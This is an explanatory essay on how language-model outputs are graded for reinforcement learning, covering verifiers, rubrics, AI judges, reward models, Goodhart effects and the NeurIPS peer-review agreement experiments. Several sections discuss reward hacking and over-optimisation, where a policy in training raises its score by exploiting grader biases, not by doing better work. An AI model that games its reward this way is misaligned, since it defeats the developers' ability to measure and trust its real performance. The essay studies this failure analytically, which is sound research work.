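# Can automated graders capture human judgment and taste? The evidence on what can and cannot be scored

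## How AI work is checked, graded and used for training

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. Its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning models, reports a run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or more than five million outputs. People cannot score outputs by hand at this scale, so developers automate the scoring. Any automated system that scores outputs is a *grader*.

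Some work, such as an arithmetic problem, is easy to grade because a program can compare the answer with a known one. A short story, a research proposal or a reply to a worried patient has no known answer, but experienced people regularly tell good ones from bad ones, often without being able to write down how they do it. It matters how far a grader can capture this judgment, because reinforcement learning only pushes a model towards what its grader rewards.

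### From exact checks to opinions

A *verifier* is a procedure that decides by a fixed rule whether an output is correct. The purest example is the proof checker for Lean, a language in which mathematicians and models can write proofs. The checker tests every step against the rules of logic, and if every step passes, the proof is valid, however odd it looks. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but checking the proof itself requires no human judgment.

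A unit test is a weaker check than Lean. It runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The rule is as fixed as Lean's, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought of, so faulty code can pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a verifier can fail in training only in this way, when the model finds an output that passes without being correct. There may be other kinds of failure, but a small set of tests makes this one more likely. Cunningham noted in *LLM verification* (2025) that mathematicians and programmers already check AI-written work with Lean and unit tests, and predicted that the habit would spread to all other knowledge work as language models get better at checking.

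No program can run medical advice to see whether it works, so developers use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader marks the output. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional, plus "pitfalls" for common mistakes. Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a two-month-old baby. A rubric might give 5 points for telling the parent to get medical care at once, 3 for asking how high the temperature is, and 1 for plain language, and take away 4 for recommending aspirin. A plainly worded answer that tells the parent to get care at once but doesn't ask about the temperature earns 6 of 9 points, or 0.67. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), such checklists are becoming the default way to train models on open-ended tasks.

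An *AI judge* usually decides whether the answer meets each criterion. This is a language model that developers prompt or train to score outputs or choose between them. The criteria affect how much the score depends on opinion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Almost any two readers will agree on whether an answer tells the parent to get care at once, but they may well disagree on whether its language is plain. Reading the answer also can't settle whether plain language deserves 1 point or 3.

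At the far end of the scale is a bare choice between two stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, built a test of 2,480 such choices from Reddit, where human preferences supply the label. There is no checklist, only the fact that people preferred one story to the other. An AI judge can read both stories and pick. The alternative is a *reward model*, a model that developers train on recorded preferences to predict which output people would prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, which Fein and colleagues also used, the reward model gives each story a score *s*, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a reader prefers story A to story B:

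P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The recorded preferences don't have to come from people. For one of the reward models behind R1, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models choose between pairs of answers, so human preferences shaped the reward model only indirectly, through what the earlier model had learned. DeepSeek showed the earlier model each pair four times with the answers in random order, averaged its choices and discarded the close calls, which left 66,000 pairs. Randomizing the order was a sensible precaution. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-generated pictures in which an AI judge that saw each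 pair in only one order chose the first picture 62.5% of the time, although the order had nothing to do with the content.

Published work uses these words loosely. For example, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also uses "verifier" for a language model that marks answers against a rubric, so readers can't tell from the word alone how exact the check is.

### The training loop

Training against any of these graders follows much the same loop. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for the version in which a verifier supplies the score. It took the existing method of training against a reward model and put a simple function in the reward model's place, one that pays a fixed amount (10, as it happened) for a correct answer and nothing for any other. A widely used algorithm for the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which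 comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The *policy*, meaning the model in training, writes a group of outputs for the same prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question and R1 used 16.
2. A grader gives each output a score, its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the output's *advantage*.
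4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable. It limits the size of each adjustment, and a penalty holds the policy near a reference copy of the model.

If a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first and last are right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one answer were right, the mean would be 0.25 and the right answer would have an advantage of about +1.73, against −0.58 for each wrong one, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

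In the basic version, every word of an output gets the same advantage, so rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any bad steps behind it. The method can still be very effective. The first R1 model was rewarded only for correct answers and the required format, and its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how an output compares with its peers for the same prompt. This opens a way to train on work that has no right answer, because a grader that can only say which of two drafts is better can still rank a group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, describe the simplest scheme, a round robin. The AI judge compares every draft with every other, seeing each pair in both orders, and a draft's reward is its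 win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Four drafts make six comparisons. If A beats all the others, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the loop runs on these numbers:

| Draft | Wins | Reward (win rate) | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

Zhang and colleagues found a problem with having the judge mark each draft separately instead of running a tournament. As a policy improves, its drafts become more alike and their marks bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, until the judge's random error is about as large as the real differences. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the error. Marks of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 become advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a difference of 0.01, which may be pure noise,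 changes the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Pairwise comparison avoids the bunching, but a judge that cannot tell two drafts apart will still pick a winner. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons between a model's own drafts as the reward for creative writing.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly in a round robin, where *N* drafts need *N*(*N*−1)/2 of them, or 28 for 8 drafts and 120 for 16. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same results from a seeded knockout that needs 14 comparisons for 8 drafts.

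Win rates don't measure absolute quality in any tournament format. Barring ties, the mean reward in a round robin is always one half, however good or bad the drafts are. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure progress by testing the policy on a separate benchmark rather than by tracking the training reward.

Developers now mix these methods according to the task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and replaced the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which learned to judge and to write at the same time.

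### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the success of verifiers into a general claim in a 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the fact that checking and solving can differ greatly in difficulty. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks run the other way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, and finding out whether it does people good would take years. The "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei gives five conditions for such a task:

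- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond marking each right or wrong.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five criteria is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can instantly check whether the eleven fit, and the size of the outer hexagon gives a number to minimize.

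Wei's claim is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the argument doesn't justify the words "law" and "proportional". Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have so far solved them. Wei also remarks that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, benchmark results provide plenty of evidence about tasks that are easy to check but very little about other tasks, because few people have measured how well models do on them.

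The list is more useful for showing where the difficulty lies in a task like judging stories. An AI judge reads a story in seconds and can read thousands at once, and a round robin turns its choices into a ranking. Money can therefore buy speed, scale and graded reward. The remaining questions are whether people agree on which stories are good and whether the judge's choices match that agreement.

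### Verifiable, objective, measurable

People often use "verifiable", "objective" and "measurable" interchangeably, and the confusion does harm. A task is *verifiable* if a fixed procedure can decide whether an output is correct. A question is *objective* if its answer does not depend on who is asked. Something is *measurable* if one can put a number on it. Whether the bison diet improves health is an objective question, and researchers could measure the answer, but no verifier could determine it during a training run. The number of votes a story gets on a website is measurable, but it reflects the voters as much as the story. A program can verify that a poem has fourteen lines without assessing whether the poem is good. Even Wei defines "objective truth" by whether everyone agrees, which is different from whether there is a fact.

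Tasks also vary in how easy they are to verify, and people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a broad set of tests for a coding task. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes the two by when the model's work can be checked. A coding task may come with tests that the model can run while it works. Only someone with the answer key can check an answer to a competition problem, so the check is available during training but not when the model meets a new problem.

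In notes presented as a beginner's draft, anruigu (2026) argues that truly non-verifiable problems are rare and that most are just hard to verify, because the available signals are subjective or noisy or because the result takes a long time to arrive. That seems right for research ideas and medical advice, but it is less obvious for stories, where it is unclear what the noisy signal would measure.

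### Taste, and what to compare a grader with

*Taste* is the ability to tell better from worse, or to choose what is worth doing, when no complete list of criteria is available. The word's meaning is unsettled; anruigu, for example, reports having changed definitions from "good judgment of vibes" to "scalable subjective supervision". Nobody can test a grader against taste in general, so each study uses a specific reference as the right answer. There are three kinds of reference.

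One standard of quality is expert opinion, such as an editor's ranking of stories or a software maintainer's decision about which changes to accept. This comes closest to what most people mean by judgment, but experts are expensive and do not always agree. A second standard is a community's reception, which is far cheaper to measure because votes, citations and sales accumulate without anyone running a study. LitBench, for example, uses Reddit preferences, which record what the readers of one site liked, and those readers may reward things an editor would cut. The third standard is a measured outcome, such as whether a proposed experiment worked. Outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they arrive late, are partly due to luck, and exist only for ideas that someone tried.

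The three can conflict. Reviewers may dislike a proposal that later works, and a paper can be cited for years before others fail to reproduce its results. A claim that a grader "matches human judgment" therefore means little unless we know which reference it matched.

It also matters whether agreement was measured on fixed outputs or while a policy was training against the grader. To measure it on fixed outputs, researchers obtain reference verdicts and count how often the grader gives the same ones. That agreement may not last in training, because the policy keeps producing new outputs and learns to repeat whatever scores well, including anything that scores well by mistake. For example, a judge that errs on one story in twenty looks excellent on a fixed set. But if most of those errors are overrated stories with long, ornate endings, a policy in training will eventually produce such endings,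 be rewarded for them and start using them in nearly every story.

To detect this, researchers need two scores: the *proxy score*, which the policy is trained on, and a more expensive and more trusted *reference score*. *Over-optimisation* is continuing to train after a rising proxy score has stopped meaning rising quality, and *reward hacking* is gaining score through faults in the grader instead of through better work. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, because it had found that more steps against a reward model could lead to reward hacking. Training with rubrics still carries this risk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with weak AI judges, the training reward kept rising while the score from a reference panel levelled off.

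Without an independent reference score, such a divergence is easy to miss. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to choose the winners during training and to score the trained policy's research reports afterwards. The scores rose from 32 to 55. They also report gains under other judge settings, but the main figures alone cannot show whether the reports improved or only became better suited to this judge.

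## What theory says about checking work and optimising a score

Much of the debate about automated graders rests on general arguments, not experiments. Optimists argue that judging work is easier than doing it, so a model that judges well can train a model to do better. Skeptics argue that training against an imperfect score destroys whatever link the score had with quality. Others argue that taste consists of knowledge nobody can put into words, so no machine can have it. Each argument is partly right but proves less than people often suppose.

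### Judging is easier than making

The hopeful argument comes from computer science. Guessing a password can take years, even though checking each guess takes an instant. Computer scientists call the class of problems that are quick to solve P, and the class whose solutions are quick to check NP. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most researchers believe they do, which would make some problems far easier to check than to solve. Anyone who has a checker can still solve the problem slowly, by proposing candidates until one passes. As Motwani and colleagues point out, the difference between making and judging is then the amount of computation the search takes.

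Something similar seems true of ordinary work. Plenty of readers can tell a gripping story from a dull one without being able to write the gripping one. Motwani and colleagues turn this intuition into a quantity that researchers can measure, the *generation-verification gap*. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of output y for prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model writes N outputs for the same prompt and picks the one it ranks highest. The gap is the expected quality of that pick minus the expected quality of a single output:

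gap = E[Q(x, y_picked)] − E[Q(x, y)]

If a model's stories average 0.50 and the ones it picks from batches of eight average 0.58, the gap is 0.08. Training could, in principle, move the average for all its stories towards 0.58.

When the model chooses between only two drafts, the gap is μ × ν. Here μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts, and ν is the judge's skill, measured as its chance of picking the better draft minus one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If two drafts differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

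The hopeful argument fails when the product is zero or negative. If all the drafts are equally good, μ is zero and the judge's choice doesn't affect quality. If the judge cannot distinguish good drafts from bad, ν is zero. If the policy has drifted towards drafts that exploit the judge's mistakes, ν is negative and following the judge lowers quality. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small enough training step, with the judge's win rates as the reward, raises quality in proportion to the gap. Their result covers a single idealised step, and both μ and ν may be quite different after a thousand steps.

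Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had already measured a version of the gap on mathematics problems, where an answer key supplies Q. Their models wrote and rated 128 answers to each problem, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the best-rated answers with that of all the answers. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap under nearly all the rating methods, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models had a positive gap. When the researchers trained models on the answers the models had selected, the gap shrank to zero within a handful of rounds.

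The models are old, and newer ones would probably start with larger gaps. But I expect the shrinking to happen more generally, because once a policy reliably produces what its judge recognizes as good, further training against that judge adds little.

Not every kind of work has a gap, either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test that found no gap on factual questions. In its own experiments with invented facts, the gap appeared only within a certain range of exposure to the data. This makes sense, because a model that has never seen a date can't produce or recognize it. Motwani and colleagues report a gap for short stories, but they had no answer key, so they used another AI judge in place of Q.

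### When checking is harder

Passwords are a convenient example, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Comparing NP with P therefore supports only the modest claim that when a solution is easy to check, checking it is usually easier than finding it.

Alignment researchers have argued over a counterexample to the idea that checking work is easier than doing it: writing a computer program that eventually halts. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and exits will do. Checking whether a given program halts can be much harder, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every possible program. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a more ordinary example. Anyone with a computer can do it, but someone who receives only the result has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

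The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has replied that such cases matter little when people delegate work. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches. The customer can ask for a taller pile rather than look for a better ruler. Likewise, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

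Checking works less well against an adversary. A program may seem certain to halt but contain a trick that keeps it running. The attacker needs to hide only one flaw, while the checker has to look everywhere for it. Christiano proposes having one AI system look for flaws in another's work, so that people need only check what it reports. This uses the same asymmetry again, because finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. Critics respond that confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. They add that nobody would have noticed flaws that people can't recognize even when shown them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that no such flaws exist.

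I think Christiano is right about most delegated work, but the reply doesn't apply well to taste. Training creates adversarial pressure even when nobody intends to deceive, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including work that the judge overrates. Sending back everything whose merit isn't obvious does little harm with sand but a lot with research ideas, since some of the best look doubtful at first. Pointing out flaws also helps less with taste, because readers can't check a critic's claim that an ending is sentimental the way they can check that a character dies in chapter two and speaks in chapter five.

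### Choosing by an imperfect score

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it, is too strong as a general law, as a short calculation shows. People usually use it to sum up the case against optimising a score.

Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve. A perfect grader that picks the best of 100 drafts gets one about 2.5 standard deviations above the average draft. Now suppose another grader's score is quality plus an independent, bell-shaped error with the same variance as quality.

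1. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The best of 100 scores is therefore about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.
3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that the expected quality behind a score is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. Here that share is one half.
4. The winning draft therefore has an expected quality of about 1.8.

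Half of the winner's apparent lead is luck, but a draft at 1.8 is still better than about 96% of the others. A perfect grader would need 16 drafts to do as well. The noisy grader gets this result even though it picks the better of two random drafts only 75% of the time. Choosing from more drafts raises the expected quality further, to 2.3 with 1,000 drafts.

However, the conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve, large values become rare very quickly. In a *heavy-tailed* one, extreme values stay common enough that a single one can be far larger than all the rest. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are independent of quality and their tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches that of outputs picked at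 random as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score can come from either an excellent draft or a huge error, and if huge errors are much more common, they produce nearly all the top scores.

A hypothetical grader scores 99 of every 100 drafts exactly right. On the other one, a fault adds a bonus to the score that is unrelated to quality, and these bonuses vary so widely that the largest one always decides the winner. This grader picks the better of two drafts 99% of the time. The table gives the expected quality of the winning draft, in standard deviations above average, for each of the graders described so far.

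| Drafts to choose from | Perfect grader | Bell-shaped error (right on 75% of pairs) | Rare, wild error (right on 99% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The 99% grader is nearly perfect when choosing between two drafts but useless when choosing among 1,000, because at least one of the 1,000 almost certainly triggers the fault. With that many drafts, the grader that is wrong on a quarter of all pairs does far better. Agreement on fixed pairs is therefore a weak predictor of how a grader will perform when selecting from many drafts, which depends more on the size and frequency of its worst errors.

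Kwa and colleagues show that the usual penalty for straying from the reference copy of the model can fail to prevent the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave like the reference copy almost all of the time and only rarely produce an output whose score is far too high. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of text sequences. Most of the results looked light-tailed and one was ambiguous. When they deliberately searched for text that the larger model overrated, they found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small, and a random sample is a poor way to find rare faults. The hopeful half of their theory also requires errors to be independent of quality,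 and they think real errors probably aren't. Capping the score rules out infinitely large errors, but a judge with a scale of 1 to 10 can still give bad stories a 10.

### Hackable proxies

These calculations describe typical results. Another line of theory asks when a proxy score is safe whatever path training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Writing J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns, the pair is hackable if, for some π and π′,

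J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

If no such policies exist, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy gives no points for the kitchen. Leaving out detail is sometimes safe, but small changes can make the pair hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy gives 1 for each, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3 points, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy wrongly scores cleaning the other two rooms higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

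The main theorem is much less forgiving. It covers any set of policies that contains what mathematicians call an open set, which roughly means that each policy in it can vary slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For policies with memory there is a short proof:

1. Take the policy that both rewards rate highest and the one that both rate lowest. Mix them by playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both rewards rise.
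2. Any other policy π matches the mixture on true reward at one value of λ and on the proxy at some value, perhaps a different one. Say these are 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The mixture at 0.5 then beats π on true reward and loses to it on the proxy, so the pair is hackable.
4. In an unhackable pair the two values must therefore coincide for every policy, and this means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

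Despite this result, the robot's proxy was safe, but only because the robot had eight possible plans and no way to randomize. Suppose it could clean the attic with a probability of 60% and do nothing else. The proxy would prefer this to cleaning only the kitchen, rating them 0.6 and 0, while the owner would prefer the kitchen, valuing them at 0.6 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms the main theorem in a different way and adds a small missing condition to the result about finite lists. Language models choose their words at random from a probability distribution that training can shift by tiny amounts, so the main theorem seems to fit them better than the finite-list result.

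The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety for graders of taste, because no judge ranks all possible policies perfectly, but it doesn't predict that they will fail. Its definition of hackability is extremely strict, since a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict.

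*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to the developer's question of whether training would make the model worse, though nobody can answer that question from the definition alone.

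### A curve that rises and then falls

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens in practice, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Paying people to score every output would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers.

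The reference score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Simple formulas fitted the reference score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The gain in the reference score was

- d(α − βd) when picking the best of many answers, and
- d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning.

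The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the first formula gives a gain that peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Larger proxies had a smaller β for this kind of selection, so selection could go further before the gain began to fall.

The bell-shaped error in the earlier calculation could not have caused the fall, because errors of that kind slow the gain but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike the ones the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, a proxy that learned to give them higher scores would score those examples correctly, but would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

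The experiment let researchers measure and forecast over-optimisation, and its curve has since shaped how people think about the problem. But researchers can't use it to locate the peak for a current AI judge of stories. The reference was also a model, so the experiment didn't measure any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

### Taste that nobody can put into words

The argument from taste is older than language models. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. We can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others and usually can't say how. Editors and senior scientists often describe their judgment in the same way. The argument against automating it runs roughly as follows:

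1. Experts judge quality partly by knowledge that they cannot state.
2. A machine can apply only criteria that somebody has stated.
3. So no machine can judge as experts do.

The first premise seems right. The second was reasonable in 1966, when a programmer had to write out every rule, but it is false of systems that learn from examples. Software now recognizes faces, although nobody has written down how people do it. Its developers trained it on labelled photographs, and the training found features that worked. A reward model learns from recorded choices between stories in the same way, so nobody has to explain a preference.

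Polanyi's point does apply to rubrics, which contain only what their authors could write down. But it limits them less than it seems to, because a criterion such as "the dialogue sounds natural" can name a quality without explaining it, and an AI judge has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training.

Some judgments depend on facts that aren't in the text, a limit that is easy to confuse with tacitness. An editor may turn down a competent story because the magazine ran three like it last year, and a supervisor may doubt an experiment because another laboratory tried it and never published the failure. A grader given only the text can't learn these judgments reliably from any number of examples, so the only possible remedy is to supply the missing facts.

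A drawback of learning from examples is that the grader's criteria become as hard to state as the expert's. Anyone can read a rubric and object to a line in it, but developers can only find out that a reward model favours long endings by testing it.

### What a learned grader still needs

The reply to Polanyi shows that a grader *could* learn taste from examples. Whether it does depends partly on how many examples it gets. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. Reward models built on today's language models may well need fewer comparisons, but expert judgments are expensive enough that the number still matters.

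After that, returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on what M comparisons can achieve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. In their mathematical model the data reveal nothing about any other output, so the most a policy can do is choose the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only like the square root of 2 log n, the same slow growth as in the table above. A policy that has moved only a divergence K from the original model faces a second ceiling, and together they give

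gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. If data are the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Optimising much harder than the data support brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

The model assumes that the quality of each output is unrelated to that of every other. This is a harsh assumption, because a learned grader is meant to apply what it learns from one story to the next. Even so, the square-root-of-log pattern closely fitted experiments with real reward models. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons, but the preferences came from another reward model rather than from people.

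The examples also have to be consistent. In the same theory, random mistakes by the people who compare outputs lower the gain but don't change how it grows with more data. Lasting disagreement among these people is worse. Suppose 70% of editors prefer spare prose, 30% prefer ornate prose, and the records don't show who made which choice. A grader trained on the pooled choices will learn to favour spare prose, and on such pairs it can match a randomly chosen editor at most 70% of the time, even with more data of the same kind.

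The hardest requirement is that the grader stay accurate on outputs unlike its examples, because training a policy tends to produce such outputs. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest work and retrain the grader. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gain. Retraining reduces the harm from unfamiliar outputs but does nothing about ordinary random error, and it requires the experts to keep judging for as long as training continues.

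### How large are the errors?

None of these results gives the size of a real grader's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything the judge favours regardless of quality, such as certain words or an answer that praises itself. In their definition, reward hacking happens when the bias term grows during training while true quality stays level or falls. But researchers usually observe only the total, so a rising score might come from better work or from more bias. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting biases of known size in a judge. Their method can show what a known bias does to training, but not how much bias the judge had to begin with.

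No theorem can supply that number, because it depends on the particular judge, the kind of work and how far training has moved the policy. For a mathematics problem, researchers can estimate it by comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key. For a story or a research idea, they can often compare them only with other people's verdicts, which also contain errors and disagreements.

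## How far human experts agree with each other

If two editors rank the same stories in unrelated orders, no grader can agree with both. How much of human taste a grader can capture therefore depends on how much experts agree with each other. The most direct way to measure this agreement is to have experts judge the same work without seeing each other's verdicts.

### Two committees for the same papers

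The best-known experiment of this kind took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that rejects about three quarters of its submissions. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) report very similar results.

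| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A disagreement rate of 23% sounds low, but two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would disagree on only 35%. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

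kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for judges who agree no more often than chance and 1 for judges who always agree. For the 2021 committees, it is (0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.34. Lopsided categories can also affect measures like kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends examining the pattern of disagreement as well.

When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they mostly agreed on which to reject but much less on which were outstanding. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the shared papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This complicates training, because a grader has to keep distinguishing good work from better work as the model being trained improves.

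To find the source of the inconsistency, Cortes and Lawrence later split each reviewer's score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the harshness, the other two parts had nearly equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so by this estimate about half of the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion.

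The personal share may be even larger. If the estimate were right, averaging three reviewers would cancel much of the personal part, and the two committees' average scores would correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers discuss papers, so an opinion held by only one committee can look like a quality of the paper.

Agreement wouldn't show that the committees were right, either. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. They therefore compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

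This is probably true, but the comparison exaggerates it somewhat. Nearly all accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Citations are also only a rough guide to quality. Still, one rejected paper later collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Twenty people, 600 pairs of designs

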